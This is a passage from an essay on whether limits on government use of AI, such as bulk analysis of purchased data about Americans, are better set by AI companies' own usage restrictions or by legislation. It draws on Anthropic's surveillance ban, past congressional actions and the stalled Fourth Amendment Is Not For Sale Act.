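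By this standard, Anthropic's surveillance ban was oddly narrow because it protected only Americans. Everyone else would have to rely on the company's general rules or their own laws. Europe's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As Constantin notes, a European AI company that wanted to refuse such work would have to rely on its contract.

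People abroad also can't vote out the American officials who control access to American models. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight. For those developers, the complaint that nobody can appeal a private company's decision applies at least as well to the government's order.

### Legislation

A red line set by statute would avoid the main objection to private ones. If Congress banned the bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans, elected representatives would have set the rule, courts could interpret it, and it would bind the department whichever model it used. An "any lawful use" clause would then exclude that analysis.

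Congress has imposed such limits before. In 2003 it used a defence spending bill to cut off funding for the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness programme, a plan to search purchases, travel and other records for signs of terrorism. In 2015 it ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Both cases also show the weaknesses of legislation. Parts of Total Information Awareness reportedly continued under other names in the classified budget, and Congress did not act on the phone records until two years after a leak revealed their collection.

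Congress has not closed the gap for purchased data. In April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. Two years later Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI, and civil liberties advocates were still asking for a ban on these purchases.

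The annual defence bill is the most obvious place for a new rule because Congress passes one almost every year and already uses it to set conditions on the department. The latest bill was still pending at the beginning of December 2026, so it does not bind the department yet. Meanwhile, the executive branch has been writing rules in the other direction, such as Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy and the June memorandum.

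Congress's failure to act is ambiguous. Anthropic can say that the law is still lagging, and the department can say that Congress considered a ban and did not pass it. The bill passed the House and died in the Senate, which gives some support to both positions. Its history does weaken the claim that legislators never thought about purchased data, though the House voted before AI could read such records as cheaply as it can now.

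Legislation could settle much of the ordinary dispute, including the status of restrictions in the weights. Congress could add a sentence to the 2018 law saying that a restriction the supplier disclosed to the government before the sale is not a supply-chain risk. The department could still reject the product, but the supplier would no longer risk a designation for disclosing its limits. Private refusals would still matter in the situation Anthropic's many hands argument is about, where a government has escaped the control of its courts and legislature and won't obey a statute.
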